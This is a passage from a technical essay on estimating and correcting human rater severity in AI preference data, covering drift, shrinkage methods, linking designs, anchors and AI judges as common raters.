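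The estimates are unbiased if eᵢⱼ averages zero given who rated what, a condition economists call exogenous assignment. It fails when the choice of rater is related to the unexplained match. Suppose A and B are equally severe on essays, but A loves poetry and scores every poem a point higher than B does. A volunteers for poems, so all the responses that A and B share are poems. The model then estimates that A is a point more lenient than B, and sharing more poems would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The model also subtracts the point from A's essay scores, so those essays look a point worse than equally good essays that B scored.

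Letting raters skip responses can cause the same problem. If raters skip the responses they particularly dislike, the average match among the remaining scores is positive. HelpSteer2's filtering by score also violates the condition.

Routing by severity can also cause a problem if a developer measures severity from earlier scores and then analyses those scores together with the new ones, because the graph then depends partly on noise in the earlier scores. Measuring severity on a separate calibration set avoids this. Random assignment prevents the match between rater and response from influencing who rates what, although raters can undo this by skipping work.

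### Raters who change

A rater's severity can also change over time. In the original worked example, the gap between P and Q came from the chain P–S–R–L–Q, and S's effect cancelled because it was the same for P and R. Suppose S scores P early, when S's effect is −1, and scores R later, when it has fallen to −2. S then gives R a 1 instead of a 2, and the calculation becomes

P − Q = 3 − 1 + 4 − 4 = 2

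The true gap is 1. The graph is still connected, but with only four ratings the model fits the scores perfectly. A 1-point drift in one rater has caused a 1-point error in the comparison that cannot be detected from the fit.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence on how consistently people judge the same pair. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68%). Agreement was 34 out of 46 (73.9%) when the original preference was "much better" and 17 out of 29 (58.6%) when it was "slightly better". This retest gives a rate of consistency, which the list of inconsistent PRISM scores does not, but the sample is small, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

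Someone whose preferences never change, but who picks their favourite only 80% of the time, would agree with themselves in 68% of repeated choices (0.8² + 0.2²), so the result isn't evidence of drift. The case for drift would be stronger if agreement fell as the interval grew, or if most changes went in the same direction. If participants rated any pairs "about the same" the second time, the 32% includes those pairs and overstates the share of outright reversals.

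### Errors with a common cause

The variance formulas assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely if a rater's mood affects a whole week's work. Sakamoto studied fixed effects on a network in which each node can have a random shock that affects all its links. A shock to one rater doesn't average out as that rater scores more responses, because the same shock affects every new score. The fixed effect estimates remain unbiased over repeated draws of the shocks, but they may not approach the true values even when the graph is well connected.

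Suppose each response gets one score in week 1 and one in week 2, always from different raters, and each rater's severity shifts randomly from week to week. Sakamoto's theorem implies that, in a large and well-connected graph, a rater's estimated effect approaches their long-run effect plus an average of their two weekly shifts. If the rater gave half their scores in each week, correcting a week 1 score with this estimate leaves an error of half the difference between the two shifts. If the shifts are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the error's standard deviation is 0.35 points. Adding responses does not reduce this error, but a standard error that assumes independent noise would keep shrinking.

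This kind of drift shows up in the residuals, because the rater's scores tend to lie above the model's predictions in one week and below them in the other. Sakamoto shows that averaging a node's residuals can recover information about its shock if the links are balanced, which here means that the rater gave a similar number of scores in each week. The developer needs timestamps to look for this pattern. If a rater worked in only one week, the shift becomes part of the estimated rater effect, and the correction removes it.

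Drift that affects everyone is much harder to detect. If every rater becomes a point stricter in week 2, and no response gets scores in both weeks, the responses from week 2 look a point worse. The model can fit the scores perfectly, even if every rater works in both weeks and the graph is well connected.

Shared working conditions could cause such a shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material makes raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of choices comes from raters in this state, and the state changes their probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the learned reward gap. Reinforcement learning can amplify this increase. If the penalty for departing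 from the original model has a weight of 0.1, the increase multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3 under the optimal policy.

The paper also shows why a large workforce may give little protection. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

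These numbers are illustrative, because the paper reports no data from raters. It presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would compare the responses of three versions of the Tülu 3 language model, so it could detect the predicted style but not show that the raters' state caused it. Most of the evidence the paper cites for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from choosing between responses. A direct test of whether raters' preferences change as their exposure to distressing material accumulates would require proprietary data on individual raters.

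## How well do rater corrections work in sparse data?

Correcting for severity removes bias but adds noise, so in sparse data it can make the estimates worse. In the worked example, only S scored P and only L scored Q, and L is 2 points more lenient than S. The uncorrected difference between P and Q has a bias of −2 points and a variance of 2σ², so its mean squared error is 2σ² + 4. The corrected difference has no bias, but it uses all four noisy scores, so its mean squared error is 4σ². Correction therefore helps only if σ² is below 2, or the standard deviation of the noise in each score is below about 1.4 points.

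A developer can also correct by a fraction w of the estimated severity gap. This leaves a bias of 2(1 − w) points and adds a variance of 2σ²w². If the true severity gap is g, the best fraction is

w = g² / (g² + 2σ²)

| Noise variance σ² | Error without correction | Error with full correction | Best fraction w | Error with best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
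| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 0.33 | 10.7 |

Partial correction has the lowest error in every row, but the best fraction depends on the true gap, which the developer doesn't know. With many raters, the developer can use the typical gap instead, which requires estimating how much severity varies between raters.

Full correction helps at higher noise levels when two raters share more responses. If S and L shared m responses instead of one, the corrected difference would have an error of 2σ² + 2σ²/m, and correction would help whenever σ² was below 2m. If raters' severities vary independently with variance τ², the average squared gap between two raters is 2τ², so full correction helps on average only if they share more than σ²/τ² responses.

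### Why raters look more different than they are

The estimated gap between S and L is the difference between their scores for R. It averages 2 points and has a variance of 2σ², so its square averages 4 + 2σ². When σ² is 2, the squared gap averages 8, twice its true value of 4. Noise inflates the estimated spread of severity in the same way in any graph, and most in sparse graphs.

As in the teacher simulations described earlier, noise also lowers the estimated correlation between rater effects and response effects.

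He and Robin show how extreme both distortions can become. They simulated wages in two sparse networks of about 7,000 workers and 3,000 firms. Workers correspond to responses, with about 1.5 ratings each, and firms to raters, with three or four ratings each.

| | Sparser network | Denser network |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 10,341 | 11,267 |
| Observations beyond the minimum needed to fit all effects | 34 | 1,259 |
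| Firms' share of wage variance: true value | 14% | 15% |
| Firms' share of wage variance: least squares | 286% | 58% |
| Correlation of worker and firm effects: true value | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of worker and firm effects: least squares | −0.84 | −0.39 |

A share can exceed 100% because a large negative covariance between the effects offsets it. The second row explains most of the difference between the networks. The sparser network has only 34 more scores than least squares could fit perfectly, so nearly all the noise ends up in the estimated effects.

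Some preference datasets have many more scores for each effect to be estimated. HelpSteer2 has about 64,000 sets of scores for about 22,000 rater and response effects, so these distortions should be far smaller there if its ratings are well spread.

### Correcting the spread by leaving ratings out

If we knew how noisy each rating was, we could subtract the excess spread. For least squares estimates,

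expected estimated spread = true spread + Σ Bᵢ σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the noise variance of rating i, and the weight Bᵢ depends only on the graph. An older correction assumes that all ratings are equally noisy and estimates a single σ² from the residuals. It can fail if, for example, the raters with the fewest ratings are also the most erratic.

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, avoid this assumption. For each rating, they predict the score from a model fitted to all the other ratings and calculate

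estimated σᵢ² = score × (score − prediction)

The prediction doesn't depend on the noise in the omitted score, so the product of that score and its prediction error equals the noise variance on average. The model doesn't have to be refitted for every rating, because the prediction error equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − Pᵢ. Here Pᵢ is the rating's leverage, a measure of how closely the fitted model follows that one score. In a rater–response graph, Pᵢ equals the effective resistance between the rater and the response.

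Suppose S also scores Q in the worked example and gives it a 4. We can leave out P, because its only rating contains no information about severity. The other four ratings form a loop, and each has a leverage of 3/4.

| Rating | Score | Prediction from the other ratings | Estimated noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S on Q | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| S on R | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| L on R | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| L on Q | 4 | 6 | −8 |

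The individual variance estimates are very unreliable, and two are negative, which is impossible for a variance. But only their weighted sum matters, and with a weight of 1/4 each, that sum is 1. L scored R 2 points higher than S did and gave Q the same score as S, so the estimated severity gap is the average difference, 1 point, and its square is 1. Subtracting the estimated noise of 1 leaves 0.

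Multiplying the two gaps also gives zero (2 × 0 = 0). This product is right on average because the noise in the scores for R is independent of the noise in the scores for Q, whereas the square of a single noisy gap is too large on average. The two responses therefore provide no evidence that the raters differ in severity, even though the least squares estimate of the difference is not zero.

The method works only if every leverage is below 1, which means removing any single rating must leave its rater and response connected. Every rating in the original chain of four fails this test. In real data, analysts have to prune the graph first. Kline and colleagues applied the method to social security records from the Veneto region of Italy, where pruning removed about half the firms and just under a third of the workers who had changed firms. Average wages in the remaining sample were about 5%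 higher, so the pruned data weren't fully representative.

Before correction, firms appeared to account for 20% of the variance in wages. The equal-noise correction reduced this estimate to 16%, and the leave-one-out method reduced it to 13%. The estimated correlation between worker and firm effects rose from slightly below zero to 0.21 among younger workers and 0.27 among older ones.

Kline and colleagues also estimated firm effects separately from younger and older workers. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.54, but correcting for noise raised it to almost 0.9. A developer who estimated rater severity separately on coding and medical responses could see a similarly low correlation and wrongly conclude that raters change their standards between topics, when most of the disagreement between the estimates is noise.

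Standard errors could also be too small when comparing groups of raters. When Kline and colleagues analysed how firm effects varied with workers' age and firm size, the correct standard errors were between about 2 and 24 times as large as those that treated the estimated effects as independent. A test of whether one vendor's raters are stricter than another's could be equally overconfident under the same assumption.

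The leave-one-out method corrects the estimated spread but leaves each rater's own estimate as noisy as before. If a rater's mood affects a whole session, the errors within that session are correlated, and the analyst has to leave out the session instead of a single score. At a bottleneck, where few responses link two pools of raters, the error in the difference between the pools can dominate the result. The corrected spread is still right on average, but its errors are lopsided, and Kline and colleagues construct special confidence intervals for this case.

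### Ridge estimation

Ridge estimation changes the estimates of individual raters and responses. It chooses the effects that minimize

Σ (score − response effect − rater effect)² + λ_q Σ (response effect)² + λ_r Σ (rater effect)²

where λ_q and λ_r control the strength of the two penalties. If we knew the response effects, a rater's estimated effect would be

Σ (score − response effect) / (number of ratings + λ_r)

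With λ_r = 3, the method keeps half of the apparent severity of a rater with 3 ratings and 99% for a rater with 300. The fewer ratings a rater has, the more the method pulls their estimated severity towards zero.

If a rater happened to receive good responses, the penalty on response effects pulls the estimates for those responses down, and the model attributes part of the difference to the rater's leniency. A very large λ_q sets all response effects to zero, and each rater's effect becomes their average score, as in re-centring. A very large λ_r removes the rater effects. The choice of penalties therefore determines how close ridge estimation comes to full correction, re-centring or no correction, and which errors it makes.

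In their sparser simulated network, He and Robin obtained a correlation of 0.34 from ridge estimation, much closer to the true 0.25 than the least-squares estimate. Ridge estimated the firms' share of the variance at 10% instead of 14%, but the equal-noise correction broke down and gave −21%. In the denser network, however, that correction gave 12% when the true share was 15%, while ridge again gave 10%. Ridge was safer in the very sparse network but less accurate once there were enough observations to estimate the noise.

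He and Robin's theory assumes equally noisy observations and a random network made up of communities. Under these assumptions, the bias and variance of the ridge estimates become predictable if the penalties grow with the logarithm of the number of effects. For the sparser network, their sufficient condition would require penalties of roughly 28. Cross-validation, which chooses the penalties that best predict new data, selected about 0.8 for workers and 2.8 for firms. The theory helps explain why ridge is stable, but it doesn't cover the penalties that worked best in the simulation.

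Ridge and leave-one-out estimates differed considerably on French wage data. In the well-connected part of the data, ridge attributed 13% of the variance to firms and 10% to the covariance between worker and firm effects, while leave-one-out attributed 7% and 1%. Both avoided the negative covariance that least squares produced, but the true values are unknown, so it's impossible to tell which was closer.

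### Optimal shrinkage

Cheng and colleagues give the two sets of effects a joint normal prior distribution, which can include a correlation between effects that often appear together. In preference data, this correlation could capture a tendency to send difficult responses to strict experts. They set the amount of shrinkage by choosing the prior's mean, variance and correlation to minimize an unbiased estimate of the total squared error.

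A simple case shows how anyone can estimate this error without knowing the true effects. Suppose k raters have independent severity estimates b̂, each with noise variance v, and we multiply all the estimates by w. An unbiased estimate of the total squared error is

(1 − w)² Σ b̂² + 2wkv − kv

The first term is the cost of moving the estimates away from the data, and the second is the cost of keeping their noise. The total is lowest when

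w = 1 − v / (average of b̂²)

If the squared estimates average 8 and noise accounts for 4 of this, w is one half. The first table has the same fraction when σ² is 2, but this calculation doesn't use the true severities. The full method applies the same principle to every effect at once and takes account of the graph.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the method's average squared error approaches that of an oracle whose settings are chosen using the true effects. This holds even if the prior is wrong, because the prior only defines the family of estimators the method chooses from. Least squares and ridge both belong to this family, so neither should have a meaningfully lower average error than the method in a large dataset that meets the assumptions, although an estimator outside the family could.

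The proof requires a connected graph and equally noisy scores whose variance the analyst knows or can estimate well. It allows weak connections, but only a limited number of eigenvalues may approach zero, and not too quickly. Preference data from a large crowd may violate this condition, since big sparse graphs tend to gain more loosely connected parts as they grow, which add tiny eigenvalues. The guarantee also applies to the average over all effects, not to each one. A truly extreme rater with few ratings will usually receive too small a correction.

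### A simulated panel and a real one

MacKay and colleagues tested rater correction in a simulation where 15 assessors scored 3,000 objects from 0 to 100. With two assessors per object, simple averaging missed the true values by a mean of about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per object with averaging, but two or three with the two-way model. Overall, the model's errors were about 60–80% as large as those from averaging. Weighting each score by the assessor's stated confidence reduced the errors by roughly another 10 percentage points.

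These gains are close to the maximum that the simulation allows. The assessors' severities had a variance of 225, the same as the objects' true values. When the three confidence levels were equally common, the noise variance averaged 117. Knowing each assessor's severity perfectly would therefore reduce the typical error of a two-score average only to about 58% of its original size (√(117/342)). With two scores per object, each assessor scored 400 objects, which is plenty to estimate 15 severities. The simulated scores also followed the two-way model, apart from the limits at 0 and 100. Correction would probably help less with a large crowd of raters who have little overlap than with a few raters who each score many objects and differ greatly in severity, as in this simulation.

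Rater bias was harder to correct in the grant panel described in the first section, since each proposal had only two scores. The two-way model would have replaced four of the ten winners chosen by averaging, and the confidence-weighted version would have replaced five.

MacKay and colleagues compared the methods by their log-evidence, which measures how probable the observed scores are under each model after averaging over its prior. It was −385 for averaging, −389 for the two-way model and −387 for the confidence-weighted version. The difference of 4 makes the scores about 55 times as probable under averaging as under the two-way model, which would normally be strong evidence. But the method with the highest log-evidence changed when they adjusted the priors or the confidence weights, so they drew no firm conclusion.

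By contrast, a conventional F-test suggests that the assessors differed in severity. Adding assessor effects reduced the sum of squared residuals from 8,602 to 4,388 and required ten extra parameters, which gives an F-statistic of about 3.2. A value at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the assessors were equally severe and the noise was normal. The differences are probably real but smaller than estimated, because noise accounts for at least a fifth of the estimated variance in severity. Partial correction would therefore have been a sensible compromise.

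### OpenAI's summary ratings

The reanalysis by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, which moved two systems trained on human feedback to the top of the ranking, used 6,312 ratings by 15 people of summaries from 19 sources. The raters agreed only modestly, with a quadratic weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values may understate the agreement, because many raters gave most summaries the top score, and kappa can be low when scores vary little.

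Some raters appeared unusual. Rater 10 tended to be severe and to avoid the ends of the scale, and raters 4 and 12 were also relatively severe. These estimates are useful for deciding whose work to review, even if they aren't precise enough to correct a ranking.

Correcting the ranking is much harder because only 371 summaries had ratings from two or more people, or about 20 for each source's separate fit. If each of the 20 had a random pair of raters, each of the 15 raters would share fewer than three summaries with other raters on average, and almost one rater would be expected to share none. Even in a connected graph, the noise in a rater's estimated severity would be at least about 80% as large as the noise in a single score. Many item response programs can still produce estimates from so little overlap by assuming that the summaries' qualities come from a common distribution. But severity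 estimates from unshared summaries then depend on each rater having received equally good ones.

Fitting each source separately also removes the links between sources. Each fit needs its own zero point, just as each component of a disconnected graph does. If the rater effects average zero in every fit, and one source's raters were all strict, that source's scores are not raised to compensate. A joint model would avoid this, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate one.

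It is also unclear how much rater severity could have distorted the original ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw. If all raters had done so, every source would have had the same raters, and constant severity would have cancelled out when the sources were compared. But a complete set of summaries for 639 articles would require at least 12,141 ratings, nearly twice the actual number. Many articles must therefore have had incomplete sets.

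A simpler check would compare two sources only on articles where the same person scored both of their summaries. The rater's severity and the article's difficulty would then cancel, so neither would need to be estimated. If the systems trained on human feedback still ranked highest, the new ranking would be much more convincing.

### Predicting a rater's next score

*PEBS* takes a different approach that doesn't require raters to share responses. It replaces the response effects with the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone's preferences:

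score = slope × predicted reward + offset + noise

Each rater has their own slope and offset. The method fits a separate line for each rater and then shrinks its slope and offset towards the average line. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the slopes or offsets between raters, and V is the noise variance of that rater's estimate. The PRISM offsets have a τ² of about 116, and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. A participant with 6 ratings therefore keeps about 56% of their estimated offset, and one with 46 ratings keeps about 91%.

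The test measured how well the method predicted held-out scores from 1,394 PRISM participants. The typical error was 25.52 points with one common line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with shrinkage, which is 8.58% lower than with the common line. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the reduction was 9.66%. The method did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more.

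These results show that knowing the rater helps to predict the score, but not that the method has separated severity from quality. Most of the gain on PRISM comes from the offsets, which reduce the error by 7.46% on their own. The offsets still improve prediction when the reward model's predictions are randomly shuffled and so contain no information about the replies. If a rater usually gives scores near 80, predicting another 80 is reasonable, whatever the reason for the high scores.

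An offset of 10 points improves the predictions equally whether a participant is lenient or, as in the earlier PRISM example, asks easy questions and gets better answers. Subtracting the offset from the scores would be right only if the participant is lenient.

The stricter tests support this concern. When the method predicted scores in a conversation it had not seen at all, the gain on PRISM fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. Part of the original gain therefore came from other scores in the same conversation, which reflect its topic and replies as well as the participant's habits.

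The slopes are ambiguous too, since a small slope could mean that a rater uses only part of the scale or that their preferences differ from those the reward model has learned. *PEBS* attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, so treating that variation as error could remove legitimate preferences.

PluriHarms is easier to interpret. Its 15,000 ratings are exactly enough for each of the 100 raters to have rated all 150 prompts. If they did, differences between the raters' average scores directly measure differences in their severity. But correction would then be unnecessary, because plain averages would already compare the prompts fairly.

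### Effects on trained models

Predicting raters' scores more accurately does not necessarily improve a reward model's choices. If a rater's slope is positive, correcting the slope and offset does not change which of two replies the model predicts that rater will score higher. In the PRISM test, the reward model's predictions agreed with 68.34% of preferences both before and after correction. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by the Bradley–Terry loss, fell by 5.7%, but the change for a typical pair was close to zero. The offset cancels when one rater compares two replies, so the lower loss must come from the slopes.

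*PEBS* also reports two experiments on models trained with the corrected rewards. One used these rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new language models on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Agreement with the preferences of unseen users rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

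Rater correction may not be the cause of these large improvements. Relabelling replaces noisy human choices with a reward model's predictions, which could help by itself. For two replies scored by the same rater, the corrected and uncorrected rewards produce the same label whenever the slope is positive. The experiment therefore needs a control model trained on pairs relabelled with the uncorrected reward.

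The other experiment used reinforcement learning. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training with the corrected reward remained stable. This is encouraging, but scaling down every reward also keeps the model closer to its starting point, because the penalty for moving away then counts for more. A fair comparison would rescale the uncorrected reward to the same range.

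Neither experiment trains a reward model on human scores corrected for estimated rater severity. A direct test would train one reward model on raw scores and another on corrected scores, then compare them on pairs that new raters had judged side by side. Severity cancels in those judgments, so a reward model couldn't do better just by learning the original raters' habits.

A dataset in which everyone rated everything would make it easier to test the corrections themselves. A researcher could delete most of the ratings to imitate a sparse project, apply least squares, ridge or optimal shrinkage to the rest, and compare the results with the averages from the full panel. If all 100 people in PluriHarms rated every prompt, each prompt's average would be a precise benchmark. Repeating the test with different numbers of shared prompts would show how much overlap each method needs to be more accurate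 than plain averaging.

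## How should responses be assigned to raters?

Assignment should depend on which comparisons the developer needs. If the developer only needs to know which of two responses to a prompt is better, the same raters should score both, because their severity then cancels without any correction. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams, four raters scored all 148 submissions. The harshest rater's average was 3.05 and the most lenient's was 5.36, but correcting for severity did not change any team's score.

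Assigning the same response to more than one rater leaves fewer ratings for new responses. This overlap is worthwhile when scores must be comparable across prompts, as they must for a quality threshold or for a reward model trained by regression.

### What overlap costs

MacKay and colleagues recommend assigning responses so that none has far fewer ratings than the rest and the spectral gap λ2 is well above zero. An even workload doesn't guarantee a large λ2. In their three small panels, every assessor did the same amount of work and every object was assessed equally often, yet λ2 ranged from 0 to 0.42.

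Suppose 100 raters give 100 ratings each. The table compares five ways to use these 10,000 ratings. The last two columns give the variance of the estimated difference between two raters and between two ordinary responses that share no rater.

| Design | Responses covered | λ2 | Severity difference | Quality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 10,000 | 0 | not identified | not identified |
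| Everyone scores the same 10 anchors, all other responses get one rating | 9,010 | 0.05 | 0.20σ² | 2.20σ² |
| Each rater shares 10 responses with random partners, all others get one rating | 9,500 | 0.01 | about 0.45σ² | about 2.45σ² |
| Two random raters for every response | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.04σ² | 1.02σ² |
| Two raters for every response, with the raters in a ring | 5,000 | 0.0005 | up to 1.00σ² | up to 1.98σ² |

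An anchor is a response that every rater scores. With k anchors, each rater's average on them has a noise variance of σ²/k, so the anchors alone give the difference between two raters a variance of 2σ²/k. If only m raters score each linking response, and the overlap is spread as evenly as possible over a large workforce, the variance is about

(2σ²/k) × m/(m − 1)

where k is now the number of linking responses that each rater scores. Sharing responses in pairs therefore doubles the variance. A rater's score on an anchor is compared with the average of a hundred scores, while a score on a paired response is compared with a single noisy one.

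Ten anchors use a tenth of the budget and leave little severity error. Of the 2.20σ² in the quality column, 2σ² is noise in the two responses' own scores, which only more ratings per response can reduce. Rating every response twice halves that noise but also halves the number of responses. Using anchors and rating the other responses once is probably better for training data, because the reward model can average over thousands of noisy scores. A test set whose individual scores matter needs a second rating of each response, and perhaps more. In MacKay and colleagues' simulated panel, calibrated estimates improved little beyond four assessors per object. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per AI output, provided the raters' assignments also overlap.

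The ring in the last row shows how much the pattern matters. Each rater shares 50 responses with each of two neighbours, so the numbers of ratings are the same as under random pairing. But the variance when comparing raters on opposite sides of the ring is 25 times as large as under random pairing, because errors add up over the 50 links between them in either direction.

*There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used such a ring with much less overlap. Each of its 99 raters evaluated four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one person's rating of one sample, the estimated difference in severity between raters on opposite sides of the ring has a standard deviation of about 5σ. Assigning each sample to a random pair of raters would have cut this to about 1.2σ, with each rater still evaluating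 four samples.

DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared similar patterns for examinations. When only some examinees had more than one rater, a common linking set scored by everyone gave the smallest standard errors, as the formula predicts. Giving every examinee two raters made the errors smaller still. In that case, errors were slightly smaller when each rater shared many examinees with two other raters than when each shared one examinee with many other raters. The circuit calculation gives the opposite answer for raters who are far apart. The disagreement may come from how the standard errors were calculated, since a formula that treats the other raters' severities as known would leave out the error that builds up around a ring. Until someone resolves this, random partners are the safer choice, because they also prevent small groups of raters from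 becoming disconnected from the rest.

### Budgets for two pools

For two pools joined by bridge responses, with one rating from the first pool and two from the second, the minimum variance given earlier was 1.5σ²/m. A standard deviation of 0.1σ therefore requires at least 150 bridge responses, or 450 ratings. With one rating from each pool, the minimum variance is 2σ²/m, which requires at least 200 bridge responses but only 400 ratings. If every response was already going to get three ratings, the developer can create the 150 bridge responses by reassigning some of those ratings to the other pool, without collecting more.

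Raters who work in both pools can also connect them. Four people who each score 50 ordinary responses in each pool also give a minimum standard deviation of 0.1σ, again for 400 ratings. But the comparison then depends on those four people applying the same standard in both pools. If each person's standard shifts between the pools by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point, the average shift of the four has a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, however many responses they score. Having 20 people each score ten responses in each pool is better.

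Differences in skill often limit both options. A French response can link two language pools only if raters in the second pool read French. MacKay and colleagues describe the design problem as a compromise between giving each object to its most expert assessors and keeping a chain of comparisons between all of them. Responses that raters can judge with general knowledge are well suited to linking groups such as coders and doctors, but they don't show how strict either group is on its own specialty.

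A dataset can be connected as a whole even if the part a developer wants to analyse is not. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British examination for physicians, and the full data were connected. The three sets of three sittings that the researchers tried were each connected too, but sittings 8 and 9 on their own fell into 19 separate subsets. If a developer plans to fit one language or one month separately, the assignment plan needs links within that language or month.

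### How many anchors do raters need?

Educational testing has some rules of thumb, but little evidence supports them. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that a recommendation of at least five common raters and five common tasks was given without justification. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, cite guidance that linking data can make up as little as 7% of the total, but found very little empirical support for it. A percentage is also the wrong unit, because precision depends on the number of anchors. For a rater with 100 ratings, 7% is seven anchors, and the estimated severity difference has a standard deviation of 0.53σ. For a rater with 1,000 ratings, it is 70 anchors, and the standard deviation is 0.17σ.

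Yeates and colleagues studied this question using a practical exam for 113 medical students. Eight groups of examiners had each seen different students, so the researchers linked the groups with films of a few students' performances. About three-quarters of the examiners took part, and each scored four films of the task they had examined. The researchers then removed films from the data and recalculated the adjustment to each student's score.

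| Films per examiner | Median correlation with the adjustments from all four |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.52 |

These correlations overstate how well the smaller sets perform, because each set is part of the four films it is compared with. Comparing pairs with no films in common avoids this overlap, and their adjustments had a median correlation of only 0.58. If the films are interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that two separate sets of four would correlate at about 0.73, and that each set would need about 13 films to reach 0.9. Four anchors per rater therefore seem too few for adjusting individual scores, even though each group's adjustment used about 37 film scores on average.

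Simulations have given more encouraging results. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that the size of the linking set barely affected estimates for examinees but had more effect on estimates for raters. The table of designs shows the same pattern. Cutting the anchors from ten to five would double the variance of the severity difference, from 0.20σ² to 0.40σ², but raise the variance of the quality difference by only 9%. A small linking set may therefore be adequate for estimating the quality of individual responses but a poor basis for deciding which raters to retrain or for comparing averages over large batches.

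### Choosing and placing anchors

The choice of anchors can matter as much as their number. In the medical exam, adjustments based on one film alone had a correlation of 0.91 with those based on four films, but for another film the correlation was only 0.36.

Anchors should cover the range of quality that the raters will meet, because some raters stretch the scale. Suppose each rater's scores follow a straight line with its own slope, and the anchors' qualities xᵢ are well known because many people scored them. The estimated difference between two raters at quality x then has a variance of about

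2σ² × [1/k + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the anchors' average quality. Consider ten anchors on a scale from 1 to 5, and a response of quality 5. If half the anchors have quality 2.5 and half 3.5, the variance is 3.4σ². With half at 2 and half at 4 it is 1.0σ², and with half at each end of the scale it is 0.4σ². The extremes have a cost of their own, however. If everyone gives an anchor the top grade, it can't distinguish a strict rater from a lenient one. Some anchors in the middle are also needed to check that the relationship really is a straight line.

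*Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000) complicates this advice. All the raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark recordings on top of their usual work. Every set of benchmarks that Myford tried was enough to put all raters and examinees on one scale. The highest-scoring recordings gave the most stable links and the lowest-scoring ones the least stable. Recordings of uneven performances also linked raters better than recordings of consistent ones, although they were harder to rate. But a stable link may not be right for the whole scale, because strong recordings alone would not reveal that two raters treat weak speakers differently. A sensible plan is to choose anchors that cover the whole range, with more where pilot raters are inconsistent.

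Anchors should also be spread over the whole project. Suppose a rater's effect falls steadily from 0 to −1 during that time. Ten anchors in the first week would give an estimate of about 0, so the rater's later scores would still be too low after correction, by a full point at the end. Spreading the ten anchors evenly would give an estimate of about −0.5, which is right on average, and a trend in the rater's anchor scores would show the drift.

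Spacing alone won't reveal a drift that all raters share. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses raters who score successive batches of work. A rater who scores every batch can put all the batches on one scale, but only if raters' standards stay constant and the work within a batch is assigned without regard to its difficulty. If every rater sees anchor A early and anchor B late, a shared drift toward harsher scoring just makes B look worse. To expose the drift, the developer can have half the raters see the anchors in the opposite order, so that each anchor's late scores fall below its early ones.

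Anchors work best when raters treat them like any other response, so it is sensible to mix them in unlabeled. When this is impossible, Yeates and colleagues offer some reassurance. They found no systematic difference between the scores examiners gave the same students live and on film.

### An AI judge as the common rater

An AI judge can score every response in a project, which connects the graph even if no two people share any work. Suppose two people score n responses each, with none in common, and the judge's errors have the same variance, σ², as theirs. Each person's average difference from the judge then has a variance of 2σ²/n, so the estimated difference between the two people has a variance of 4σ²/n. With 100 responses each, that is 0.04σ². Without the judge, each person would have to score 50 anchors to get the same precision. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models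 and neural automated essay scoring* applies automated scoring to a similar problem, in which separate sets of raters mark separate groups of examinees.

Language model judges are rarely too expensive to use. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 110,571 calls cost about $460, or less than half a cent each. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The twelve models' average scores on the Brazilian essays differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study, all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater.

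A common rater with this kind of severity does no harm as long as the severity is constant. If a judge is 189 points too strict with everyone's responses, every human rater's estimated effect shifts by the same amount, and the differences between them stay the same. The judge can do harm if it treats some responses differently from others.

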